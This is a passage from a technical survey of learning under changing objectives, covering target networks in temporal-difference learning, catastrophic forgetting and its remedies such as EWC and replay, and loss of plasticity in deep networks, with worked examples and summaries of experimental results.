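- The learning rate doesn't fall to zero.

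The results cover off-policy data and nonlinear predictions, though batch noise leaves the learner near the stable point rather than exactly at it.

The last assumption matters because very small steps remove the benefit of a fixed copy period. If $K\alpha$ is tiny, the learner hardly moves between copies, so $K$ frozen steps amount to one ordinary TD step of size $K\alpha$. Fellows and colleagues show that as the learning rate approaches zero, stability depends only on the ordinary TD update, whatever the copy period. A learner that relies on its target network for stability can therefore become unstable late in training if the learning rate keeps falling while the copy period stays the same.

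The first assumption rules out the w and 2w example. Fellows and colleagues argue that adding regularisation terms that vanish when $w=u$ can always satisfy it without moving TD's stable points. But this can conflict with the second assumption. Suppose the average step on a frozen surface is proportional to $-aw+bu$. Ordinary TD sets $u=w$, so its average step is proportional to $(b-a)w$, and it diverges if $b$ exceeds $a$. The added terms can change $a$ and $b$ but not $b-a$. Stable descent on the frozen surface requires a positive $a$, and each exact fit then multiplies $w$ by $b/a$. This ratio is above 1 because $b$ still exceeds $a$, so no regularisation of this kind can help when there is only one parameter.

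A target network also doesn't change the quality of the solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point for a related method. The delay makes learning steadier, but if the features allow only a poor stable point, the learner still converges to it.

### The cost of waiting

Delayed targets slow the spread of information about rewards. Suppose a corridor of 100 states leads to a reward at the far end, every prediction starts at zero, and the learner keeps a table. Before the first copy, only the last state has a nonzero target. After the copy, the state before it has one too, and so on. News of the reward moves back one state per copy, however many updates the learner makes in between. If the learner copies every 1,000 steps, the first state can't learn about the reward for 99,000 steps. With ordinary TD, a single pass through the states from last to first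 would be enough to start raising every prediction. (Targets that contain several real rewards before the predicted value also reduce the delay. With ten rewards in each target, the news moves back ten states per copy.)

On the other hand, a longer wait lets the learner average out more noise. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, work out the trade-off for a table, where the exact outer iteration always converges. If $E_n$ is the largest error in the predictions at copy $n$, then on average

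$$E_{n+1} \le \gamma E_n + \text{inner error},$$

and the inner error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Early in training, $E_n$ is large and a rough fit is good enough to make progress, so short periods are efficient. Later, the inner error prevents further progress unless the periods get longer. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the period should grow by a constant factor from copy to copy. The best fixed period needs more samples, though in the worst case only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

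Their experiments show the same trade-off. In a small grid world, periods that were too short made performance plateau early, while long ones slowed learning but let performance keep improving. Increasing the period during training gave fast early progress without the plateau. They also trained a DQN agent on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Training with short periods sometimes failed entirely, and increasing the period made it more stable. They trained this agent with plain SGD instead of the usual Adam optimiser to stay close to the theory, so the best schedule could differ in a standard agent.

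In both experiments the learning rate fell during each frozen period and went back up after each copy, much like the restarts that help a learner follow other kinds of drift.

Simulations by Lee and He show a similar pattern for policy evaluation with linear predictions. Their methods with target variables learned more slowly than standard TD at first, but later had smaller errors and less variance.

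### Do deep agents still need a target network?

Target networks became standard after DQN because they worked well in practice, before anyone had a good theory of them. Some recent agents do without them by changing the network that makes the predictions.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, regularise TD with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, and an $\ell^2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters. They prove that TD with both can converge without a target network, even on off-policy data, if the learning rate falls suitably and the parameters stay bounded.

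The w and 2w example gives a rough idea of why normalisation can help. It diverges because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If we rescale both features to 1, the target becomes $\gamma w$, which is closer to zero than $w$, and the learner converges. With many features, equal size isn't enough, because a change in the parameters can still affect the next state's prediction more than the current one's.

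Their agent, PQN (parallelised Q-network), uses layer normalisation and has no target network. It also drops DQN's large memory of past experience and gathers data from many copies of the environment at once. They report that PQN converges on Baird's counterexample where versions without regularisation fail. On Atari it is competitive with Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, and it can train up to 50 times faster than DQN without needing more experience.

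This shows that a strong deep Q-learning agent can work without a target network, but not how much the target network contributed to DQN, because PQN changed several things at once. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains that PQN also replaces DQN's one-step targets with $\lambda$-returns, which mix targets containing different numbers of real rewards and so bootstrap less. PQN's speed comes partly from running everything on one graphics processor, which the large memory would have made impractical. A cleaner test would vary the copy period in otherwise identical agents, with and without normalisation, and tune the learning rate separately for each.

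*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) reviews two methods that restrain the learner without a target network. DeepMellow changes how the target combines the values of the next actions, and learns faster without the delay that a target network adds. Functional regularisation computes targets from the current network but penalises predictions that move too far from an earlier network's predictions, so new reward information can spread immediately. The paper's own method keeps a separate target network but adjusts it continuously by gradient steps instead of copying the current network.

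*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) describes a compromise by Vincent and colleagues in which the learner and its target share every layer except the last, which saves memory. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compromises differently, by keeping the target network and favouring updates on which the delayed and current estimates agree, because a stale target is less likely to mislead the learner in those cases.

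Ordinary periodic copying is still used. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains a model to learn new tasks from recorded experience and copies its target parameters every 100 steps. For one network of about 2.9 million parameters, the copy requires about 11 MiB of memory and one extra pass through the network per batch, but only during training.

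## What happens to an old solution when the task changes?

When training switches from one task to another, the old task's loss surface stays where it was. The learner starts to descend the new task's surface, which usually takes it away from the old minimum. Forgetting is the height it gains on the old surface as it goes. (Loss of plasticity is a separate problem.)

### The cost of a move

Suppose the old task's loss is

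$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10x^2 + 0.1y^2\right),$$

so its minimum is at the origin, with curvature 10 along $x$ and 0.1 along $y$. A move to $(0.1, 1)$ raises the old loss by 0.1, while a move to $(1, 0.1)$ raises it by about 5. The two moves have the same length, so the distance a network's parameters have travelled is a poor guide to how much it has forgotten.

With many parameters, a small move $\Delta$ from the old minimum raises the old loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top\nabla^2L_{\text{old}}\,\Delta$, so distance alone can be a misleading measure of forgetting. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) found that a network trained on five tasks in sequence ended up closer to its first solution than a jointly trained network did, yet had forgotten far more of the first task.

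Now let the new task's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1.1)^2$. The points $(0.1, 1)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ and every point on the line between them solve it perfectly. Large networks also often have many solutions to a task. Gradient descent on the new task is not steered toward the solution with the lowest old loss. It moves equally in $x$ and $y$ and stops at $(0.55, 0.55)$, where the old loss is 1.53.

### Elastic weight consolidation

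Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty that steers the learner towards cheaper solutions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) attaches each parameter to its old value with a spring, and makes the spring stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task. The learner minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

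where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its parameters. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, and it needs only first derivatives to compute.

In the example, $F$ is 10 for $x$ and 0.1 for $y$. The table compares EWC at $\lambda = 1$ with a penalty that gives both parameters the average stiffness, 5.05.

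| Method | End point | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.55, 0.55) | 1.53 | 0 |
| Equal penalty | (0.16, 0.16) | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| EWC | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The equal penalty holds back $y$, which the learner could have moved with little harm to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels in a new fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC allowed it to do both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

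EWC approximates the old loss surface with one curvature value per parameter, so it misses curvature that involves two parameters together. If the old loss were $5(x-y)^2$, raising both parameters by 1 from a minimum would leave the loss unchanged, but EWC would add a penalty of 10. It would add the same penalty for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, which would increase the loss by 20.

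EWC also considers the old loss's curvature only at the minimum. If that loss grows with the fourth power of a parameter, the curvature there is zero and EWC lets the parameter move freely, however high the loss gets further out. Mirzadeh and colleagues found signs of a similar problem on rotated digits. With 5 epochs of training, the line from the first solution to the second started in directions of high curvature for the first task. With 20 epochs, it started in directions of low curvature, but the first task's loss still rose considerably along the way.

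### The current surface and the joint surface

The sum $L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{new}}$ is the joint surface. If the set of tasks is fixed, so is this surface, whatever order the tasks arrive in. What changes at a switch is the part of it that the learner can see. (If new tasks keep arriving, each one adds a term and the joint surface moves as well.)

In the example, the joint loss at the origin is 0.605. As the learner descends the new task's surface, the joint loss first falls to 0.43 and then rises to 1.53. Methods that reduce forgetting usually estimate the missing part of the joint surface. EWC replaces it with a quadratic, which is exact in this example, so the EWC solution in the table is also the joint minimum. Replay methods estimate it by storing some old examples and mixing them into later batches.

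The joint minimum could still be hard to reach if a ridge separates it from the old solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on rotated digits and on photographs divided into tasks. They trained a network on the first task, then continued from the same parameters, once on the second task alone (the sequential solution) and once on both tasks together (the joint solution). The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the first solution to the joint one, but rose along the line to the sequential one. The second task's loss also stayed low along the line between the joint and sequential solutions.

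On a bowl-shaped loss surface, low loss at both ends of a line guarantees low loss in between. The finding was that deep networks can also behave this way, in one experiment over as many as 20 tasks, so forgetting in these cases didn't result from an unavoidable ridge of high loss. This behavior depended on a shared starting point and some common structure between the tasks. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) later reported that the solutions found by replay also stay in the first task's low-loss region.

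### The stability gap

Testing a network only at the end of each task can miss how far its accuracy on old tasks falls during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. Even with replay, accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after a switch and then partly recovered. They call this the stability gap.

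One of De Lange and colleagues' benchmarks divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. At the end of training, a network with replay had an average accuracy of 32.9% over all the tasks, so it averaged at least 29% on the first 19 even if it was perfect on the last. But they also took the network's lowest accuracy on each old task since it had learned that task, and the average of these was only 0.5%. When they tested the network only every 1,000 steps, that average was 3.6%.

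Tests at the end of each task miss the gap because performance falls and recovers between them. They also measure the network when it has had the longest time to recover.

Such a fall can happen even when the learner remembers the old task perfectly. Suppose the new task in the quadratic example is 100 times steeper, with loss $50(x+y-1.1)^2$, and the learner descends the exact joint surface in very small steps. The old task's gradient is zero at its minimum, so the first step follows only the new task's gradient. The joint loss falls throughout, but the old loss soon rises to 1.2, when the learner reaches about $(0.49, 0.56)$. The old loss then drops to 0.06 as the learner moves along the new task's valley to $(0.01, 1.09)$.

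The gradient of EWC's penalty is also zero at the old solution, so EWC doesn't counter the first step. De Lange and colleagues found the gap with penalties on parameter changes and with several kinds of replay. In a test with rotated digits, the gap grew as the tasks became less alike.

### Why does reinforcement learning forget less?

Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers, or by reinforcement learning on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods cause models to forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the language model was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting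 on unrelated benchmarks and trained dozens of models with different settings to compare each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while models trained with SFT forgot more as they improved.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller problem that they could train to convergence. A network looks at a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so an 8 is a correct answer to a 2. The network had previously learned to classify clothing as well, and its loss of accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi$ for the fine-tuned one, they computed

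$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

averaged over inputs from the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. In the language models it explained 71%. The change in parameters weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix, which is close to what EWC penalises, explained only 58% in the digit problem.

This KL divergence is measured on the new task, so it is odd that it predicts damage to the old one. For a small move $\Delta$, it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix on the new task's inputs. The rise in the old task's loss has the same form, but with the old task's curvature in place of $F$. The divergence should therefore predict forgetting well if the directions that change the model's answers on the new task also change its answers on old ones. This is not guaranteed, and Shenfeld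 and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain the link.

They attribute the smaller KL to the way on-policy training reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, another right answer 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. An idealised on-policy update lowers the wrong answer to 1% and keeps the right ones in the same proportion, at 79.2% and 19.8%. SFT on labels that always use the rarer right answer might raise that answer to 98.5%, leaving the other right answer at 0.5% and the wrong one at 1%. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is about 1.6 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

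Two further experiments support this account. In the digit problem, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, they compared four methods, and the two that used on-policy data caused less forgetting, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

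### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting but find a weaker link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the tasks they hadn't trained on, including mathematics and safety tests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes in percentage points were:

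| Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy method, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

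Chen, Razin and colleagues also measured KL on the training task, in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues, using 100 evaluation examples. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with the 71% from Shenfeld and colleagues, who fitted a curve. Pooling the tasks may also weaken the correlation, since typical KL values differ greatly between them. In the smaller Llama model, one version of SFT had a KL of 797 and a drop of 25 points when the task was arithmetic, but a KL of 39 and a drop of 35 points when it was general knowledge.

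Comparisons within a task are more informative. Chen, Razin and colleagues report results for two small models on three tasks, and GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six cases. They also compared two versions of SFT, one trained on a larger model's answers and the other on the original model's own correct answers. The version with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six cases. KL therefore distinguishes on-policy from supervised training better than it predicts which supervised run will forget less.

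The version trained on the model's own answers is also hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. SFT on such answers should then cause very little forgetting, but it caused a lot. Its KL was also far higher than GRPO's, so training evidently didn't end at that closest distribution. This may be because the model overfitted to a few fixed answers per prompt. When Chen, Razin and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

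In a simulation with simple probability distributions, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that even on-policy training began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did.

### Replaying the model's own answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replay old tasks using the model's own answers, where ordinary replay would use the original reference answers. After each task, the model answers some old prompts, a scorer selects the best answers, and these join the training data for the next task.

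Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on eight tasks in sequence. Without replay, one model's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 percentage points. With replayed data equal to 1% of the size of the new task's data, the fall was 4.27 points using reference answers and 2.29 points using answers the model generated itself. The model already assigns its own answers a high probability, so training on them preserves its behaviour on old prompts instead of shifting it towards different wording.

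Being on-policy wasn't enough, though. With ten times as much replay, the fall was 0.65 points with the model's best answers, 1.37 with reference answers and 3.47 with the model's worst answers, so selection clearly matters. The worst answers were less accurate and presumably less probable, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain their results with a bound on forgetting that they credit to *RL's Razor*. Their bound uses KL on old prompts, whereas *RL's Razor* reports an empirical relation with KL on new ones. KL on old prompts is more directly connected to forgetting, but measuring it requires access to those prompts.

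### Limiting the drift after a switch

*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) returns to distance between parameters, but varies the strength of the pull towards the old solution over time. Its optimiser sets a budget for how far the parameters may drift from the solution they had at the last switch. The pull strengthens when the drift exceeds the budget and weakens when the drift falls below it.

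The experiment trained a small set of added parameters in a pre-trained network on 100 image-classification tasks in sequence. Final accuracy was 0.66% with Adam and 73.12% with the drift budget, compared with 79.85% for joint training. Clearing Adam's record of past gradients at each switch didn't help, so stale gradients alone don't explain the collapse. EWC, a tuned constant-strength penalty, and a hard limit on distance all did worse than the drift budget's adaptive pull.

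The adaptive pull treats every parameter equally, as the unsuccessful penalty in the EWC experiments did. Its success suggests that choosing when to hold the learner back can matter as much as choosing which directions it may move in. Li and colleagues also found that forgetting closely followed the drop in margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. This is almost true by definition, because the network gets an image wrong once its margin falls below zero. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same network on the same tasks, where changing only how far the parameters could drift prevented most of the forgetting.

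## Why do networks lose the ability to follow later changes?

After long training on changing tasks, a network can reach parameters where gradient descent makes little progress on the next task, even though a new network would learn that task easily. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, because a network can keep its performance on every old task and still be unable to learn a new one.

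The decline takes two forms. In loss of trainability, the network can no longer reduce its training loss on a new task. In loss of generalisation, it fits the new training data but does worse on unseen examples than a network trained from scratch. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out that loss of generalisation has received less attention.

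### A flat start on every later surface

The parameters at the end of one task are the starting point for the next, so earlier training determines where the network starts on each new loss surface, and therefore the slope and curvature there. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one such unit and outputs $v\max(0,wx)$, and all its inputs $x$ are positive. If one large step on an early task takes $w$ below zero, the output is zero for every input, and small changes to $w$ or $v$ make no difference. New targets can change the loss in this region, but the gradient stays zero, so gradient descent can't change $w$ or $v$, even if $w=v=1$ would solve the new task perfectly.

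### The reference demonstration

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, turned the ImageNet photograph collection into thousands of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two classes using 600 training images of each. The tasks don't get harder, so falling accuracy on new tasks means the network is learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen substantially at every learning rate shown, to about the level of a linear classifier or below. A 2023 preprint with the same title reports one such fall, from 89% to 77%.

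In a second test, the network learned 5 classes of photographs, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting did not cause this drop, because the network kept training on the old classes.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk, using PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Since the environment stayed the same, the landscape moved only because the agent's policy, data and value estimates changed.

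Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units during training. It scores each hidden unit by a running average of

$$|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the unit with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new unit has no effect on the output until training gives it one, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacements can be rare: in the test with growing classes, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates. The network moves to a point at nearly the same height on the surface, but with a fresh unit for gradient descent to use.

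Continual backpropagation prevented the decline in both photograph tests. With a slight L2 penalty added, it also kept the ant improving at constant friction.

### Primacy bias

This damage can occur very early in reinforcement learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a tendency to overfit early experience that harms later learning. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. In one run, they paused after 100 steps and made 100,000 updates on that experience alone before resuming normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

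*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) briefly mentions one explanation, bootstrapped targets. Early in training, the agent's value predictions are nearly arbitrary, and so are the targets computed partly from them. An agent that makes many updates on little data shapes its internal features around these targets. When the targets improve, the network has to learn them starting from features built for the wrong ones. The agent also collects poor data because its policy is poor.

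In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with random parameters, which soon approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough data to succeed but couldn't learn from it.

They therefore reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals but kept the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated control tasks, Soft Actor-Critic's score rose from 501 to 656. Discarding the stored experience at each reset was very harmful. The resets also cleared the optimiser's running averages, so the gains don't show which part of the old agent caused the problem.

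### Inactive units, large weights and stale averages

Inactive units are the most visible symptom. In the ant experiments, most of the units became dormant. Replacing them can restore learning. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) switched a network from SGD to continual backpropagation halfway through a run, and its loss, which had been rising, fell. This is stronger evidence of repair than most remedies have, because experimenters usually apply them from the start, which tests only prevention. However, inactive units are not a reliable measure of the problem, because a network can lose plasticity while most of its units still respond.

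Weights also tend to grow during training, which can make the network harder to change. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant often leaves the output almost unchanged. If the weights are ten times larger, the gradient is then ten times smaller, and the resulting step is small compared with the weights it has to turn. Lyle and colleagues define an effective learning rate to capture this:

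$$\frac{r}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\ \text{for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{r}{\lVert w\rVert}\ \text{for Adam}.$$

Tenfold growth in the weights therefore cuts the effective rate a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for Adam.

An L2 penalty limits this growth. In Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet test, a network with the penalty kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. With the ant, the penalty made the collapse less severe but kept the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

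The optimiser can also carry gradient averages from an old task into a new one. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a longer-running average of their squares. If gradients suddenly become 1,000 times larger after a task switch, the second average adjusts more slowly than the first. At Adam's usual settings, the steps then briefly exceed six times their normal size, which could push units into flat regions.

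Dohare and colleagues found that a specially tuned Adam made PPO's failure on the changing floor less severe but didn't prevent it. Adam's stale averages can't be the only cause, because networks trained with plain SGD, which keeps no averages, also lost plasticity on digits with shuffled pixels.

### Vanishing curvature and falling feature rank

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of each new task's surface as the task began. In a network with ordinary training, many directions had clear curvature at task 50, but only a few did by task 300. The network lost this curvature before it failed to learn.

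They explain why it matters with a simplified network whose predictions are linear in its trainable weights. With squared error, the prediction error splits into independent components, and $K$ steps of gradient descent multiply each by

$$(1-r\lambda)^K,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in the corresponding direction of parameter space. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a curvature of 0.1 leaves less than 0.01% of the error, but a curvature of 0.0001 leaves 99%. These are the flat directions in which a learner lags furthest behind a moving minimum. If too much of a new task's error lies in them, the network can't learn the task in the time available.

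Digit images with shuffled pixels help separate the effect of past training from the difficulty of the new task. Prakash and colleagues prove that in a very wide, untrained version of their simplified network, shuffling the pixels leaves the relevant curvatures unchanged. Each shuffle is equally easy for a new network, so a collapse over many shuffles must come from the effect of training on the network.

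Falling feature rank is closely related. The rank counts how many independent patterns of activity a layer produces across the inputs. A layer with 500 units has a rank of 1 if they all rise and fall together. Prakash and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps this rank high, alone and with an L2 penalty, against other remedies:

| Method | Where it lost plasticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | all four tests |
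| Feature-rank penalty | all four tests |
| L2 penalty | ImageNet pairs |
| Continual backpropagation | growing set of classes |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | shuffled digits |
| Feature-rank penalty with L2 | none |

The fourth test was the ant on a changing floor. A high feature rank was evidently not enough on its own. The combined penalty worked in every test, which supports the curvature account. But an L2 penalty also limits weight growth, so the result doesn't isolate curvature as the cause.

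Two rows conflict with the results of Dohare and colleagues, who found that L2 worked on the ImageNet pairs and continual backpropagation worked on the growing set of classes. Both teams searched over settings, so whether these remedies work seems to depend on details that neither team has identified.

### Regions that gradients cannot leave

Joudaki and colleagues argue that gradient descent doesn't repair the damage because parameter space contains regions where the gradient always points along the region, never out of it. The regions they study are flat like a plane, so steps of any size stay inside them. These regions come from the network's structure, so they can stay in place while the data and targets change.

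The plateau of the inactive ReLU unit is one example. If a unit's response is flat for every input it receives, its incoming weights get no gradient and stay fixed. (A new task with different inputs may reactivate it.)

The other kind contains cloned units. Suppose a network outputs

$$v_1h(w_1x) + v_2h(w_2x),$$

with $w_1=w_2$ and $v_1=v_2$. The two units respond identically and receive identical gradients, so they stay identical after every step. On every snapshot landscape, the slope that would separate them is exactly zero, and the network learns as though it had fewer units. Joudaki and colleagues prove a more general version in which individual weights can differ as long as certain sums match. It covers SGD, momentum and Adam, provided the optimiser starts afresh when the cloning begins. Weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

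To test this, they trained a small network, then built a wider one whose extra units were clones. With SGD, the clones stayed identical. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, let them separate. Noise in the gradients did too, and in simple networks a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the separation. Clones in vision transformers also separated but stayed nearly identical. Normalisation layers did not separate existing clones, although they helped keep units from becoming inactive or duplicated.

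The proof covers networks already inside such a region, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact clones. Joudaki and colleagues argue that training still pushes networks towards these regions, because compressing features into a few shared patterns helps on the current task. On a sequence of 40 image tasks, training accuracy fell as the number of inactive or duplicate units rose. But the sensitivity to noise suggests that many of these regions are more like saddles than valleys, so near-clones could drift apart on their own. It is still unclear how often real networks are trapped.

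### Keeping every direction usable

Rosseau and colleagues try to prevent the damage without knowing the next task. They define plasticity as the fraction of avoidable loss that a network can remove within a given budget, averaged over possible tasks. If any task might come next, the network should be able to change its predictions about equally fast in every direction. Otherwise it will learn slowly when a task requires changes in its slower directions.

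Their practical target is dynamical isometry, in which each layer passes on small changes without stretching or shrinking them. This requires all of the layer's singular values, the factors by which it stretches changes, to be close to 1. Controlling only the average size of the weights doesn't guarantee this. A layer with singular values of 1.4 and 0.2 has a mean squared singular value of 1, but three such layers in a row can shrink a change 125-fold.

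For a square weight matrix $W$, they add the penalty

$$\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert^2,$$

which is zero when every singular value of $W$ is 1. Their optimiser, AdamO, applies this penalty separately from Adam's running averages. The penalty can also revive inactive units. It pushes the units' incoming weight vectors to stay at right angles to one another, so when active units move, inactive ones can move too.

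AdamO matched or beat earlier methods on tasks with shuffled pixels, shuffled labels and random labels. It also maintained PPO's performance over 20 cycles of four small games, while standard PPO lost its ability to learn. The penalty added a few per cent to training time. An ordinary ReLU network can't be exactly isometric, because inactive units block some changes completely.

### Can a measurement predict plasticity?

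If feature rank or curvature causes the decline, it should predict which saved networks will learn well. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that feature rank can fail completely as a predictor. In their counterexample, a network with 100 possible inputs would have an effective feature rank of 98, close to the maximum. But every gradient is zero, because the new task depends only on a pattern that the features can't express and the output weights are zero. A wide enough random network would very probably remove most of the loss in one step.

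Their alternative is optimisation readiness, which uses the new task's own gradient:

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\times\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the full gradient, $\hat g$ the gradient from a small batch, and $L$ the current loss. The first factor measures how strong the slope is, and the second measures how reliably a small batch estimates it.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of saved networks and checked how often each measure correctly predicted which network's loss would fall by a larger fraction over 100 steps. Random guessing would be right half the time.

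| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective feature rank | 70% | 87% |
| Curvature rank | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

On the digits, networks with more active units tended to learn less well. Optimisation readiness has a built-in advantage because it uses the new task's labels and measures the slope that training will follow. It can identify a network that is about to learn poorly, but not how the network got that way.

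### What grokking suggests about generalisation

A network that still fits new data may generalise badly because it keeps its old features. Lyle and colleagues compare this with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. They train small transformers to add modulo 117, using 20% of the possible pairs. Most of the networks fit those pairs almost perfectly within about 1,000 steps but can take far longer to generalise. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that the process that eventually replaces the memorising features can also replace features left over from earlier tasks.

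They try to trigger this process by returning the weights to their initial size after each update and periodically raising the learning rate. They report that this induced grokking and improved generalisation in reinforcement learning and in image classifiers whose dataset grew during training. The increase in learning rate has to be temporary, because large steps help the network discard old features but prevent the fine adjustments needed for the best final performance. These results support the conjecture but do not prove that the two delays have the same cause, since larger steps change many things besides features.

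### Do abrupt tasks exaggerate the problem?

Most of these benchmarks switch between unrelated tasks hundreds of times, which few real systems have to do, so they may overstate the problem in practice. Liu and Mou found much less decline when tasks changed gradually, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. When they kept all the old data and added related classes, the final drop in accuracy was 5%, much less than in the ImageNet sequence.

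Networks can also lose plasticity without abrupt switches. The ant's performance collapsed on a floor that never changed, and primacy bias can occur without a change of task. In Wang and colleagues' regression test, one input bit flips every 1,000 examples while the rule for the labels stays fixed, and the networks still lost plasticity. Those networks had only two hidden layers of five units each, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

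The evidence on network size is mixed. On shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues found that their smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. On a different task, Joudaki and colleagues found that the advantage of continual backpropagation over SGD grew with network size. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive, so how much plasticity these models lose over a realistic number of training phases is still an open question.

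## How can movement of the surface be told apart from learning?

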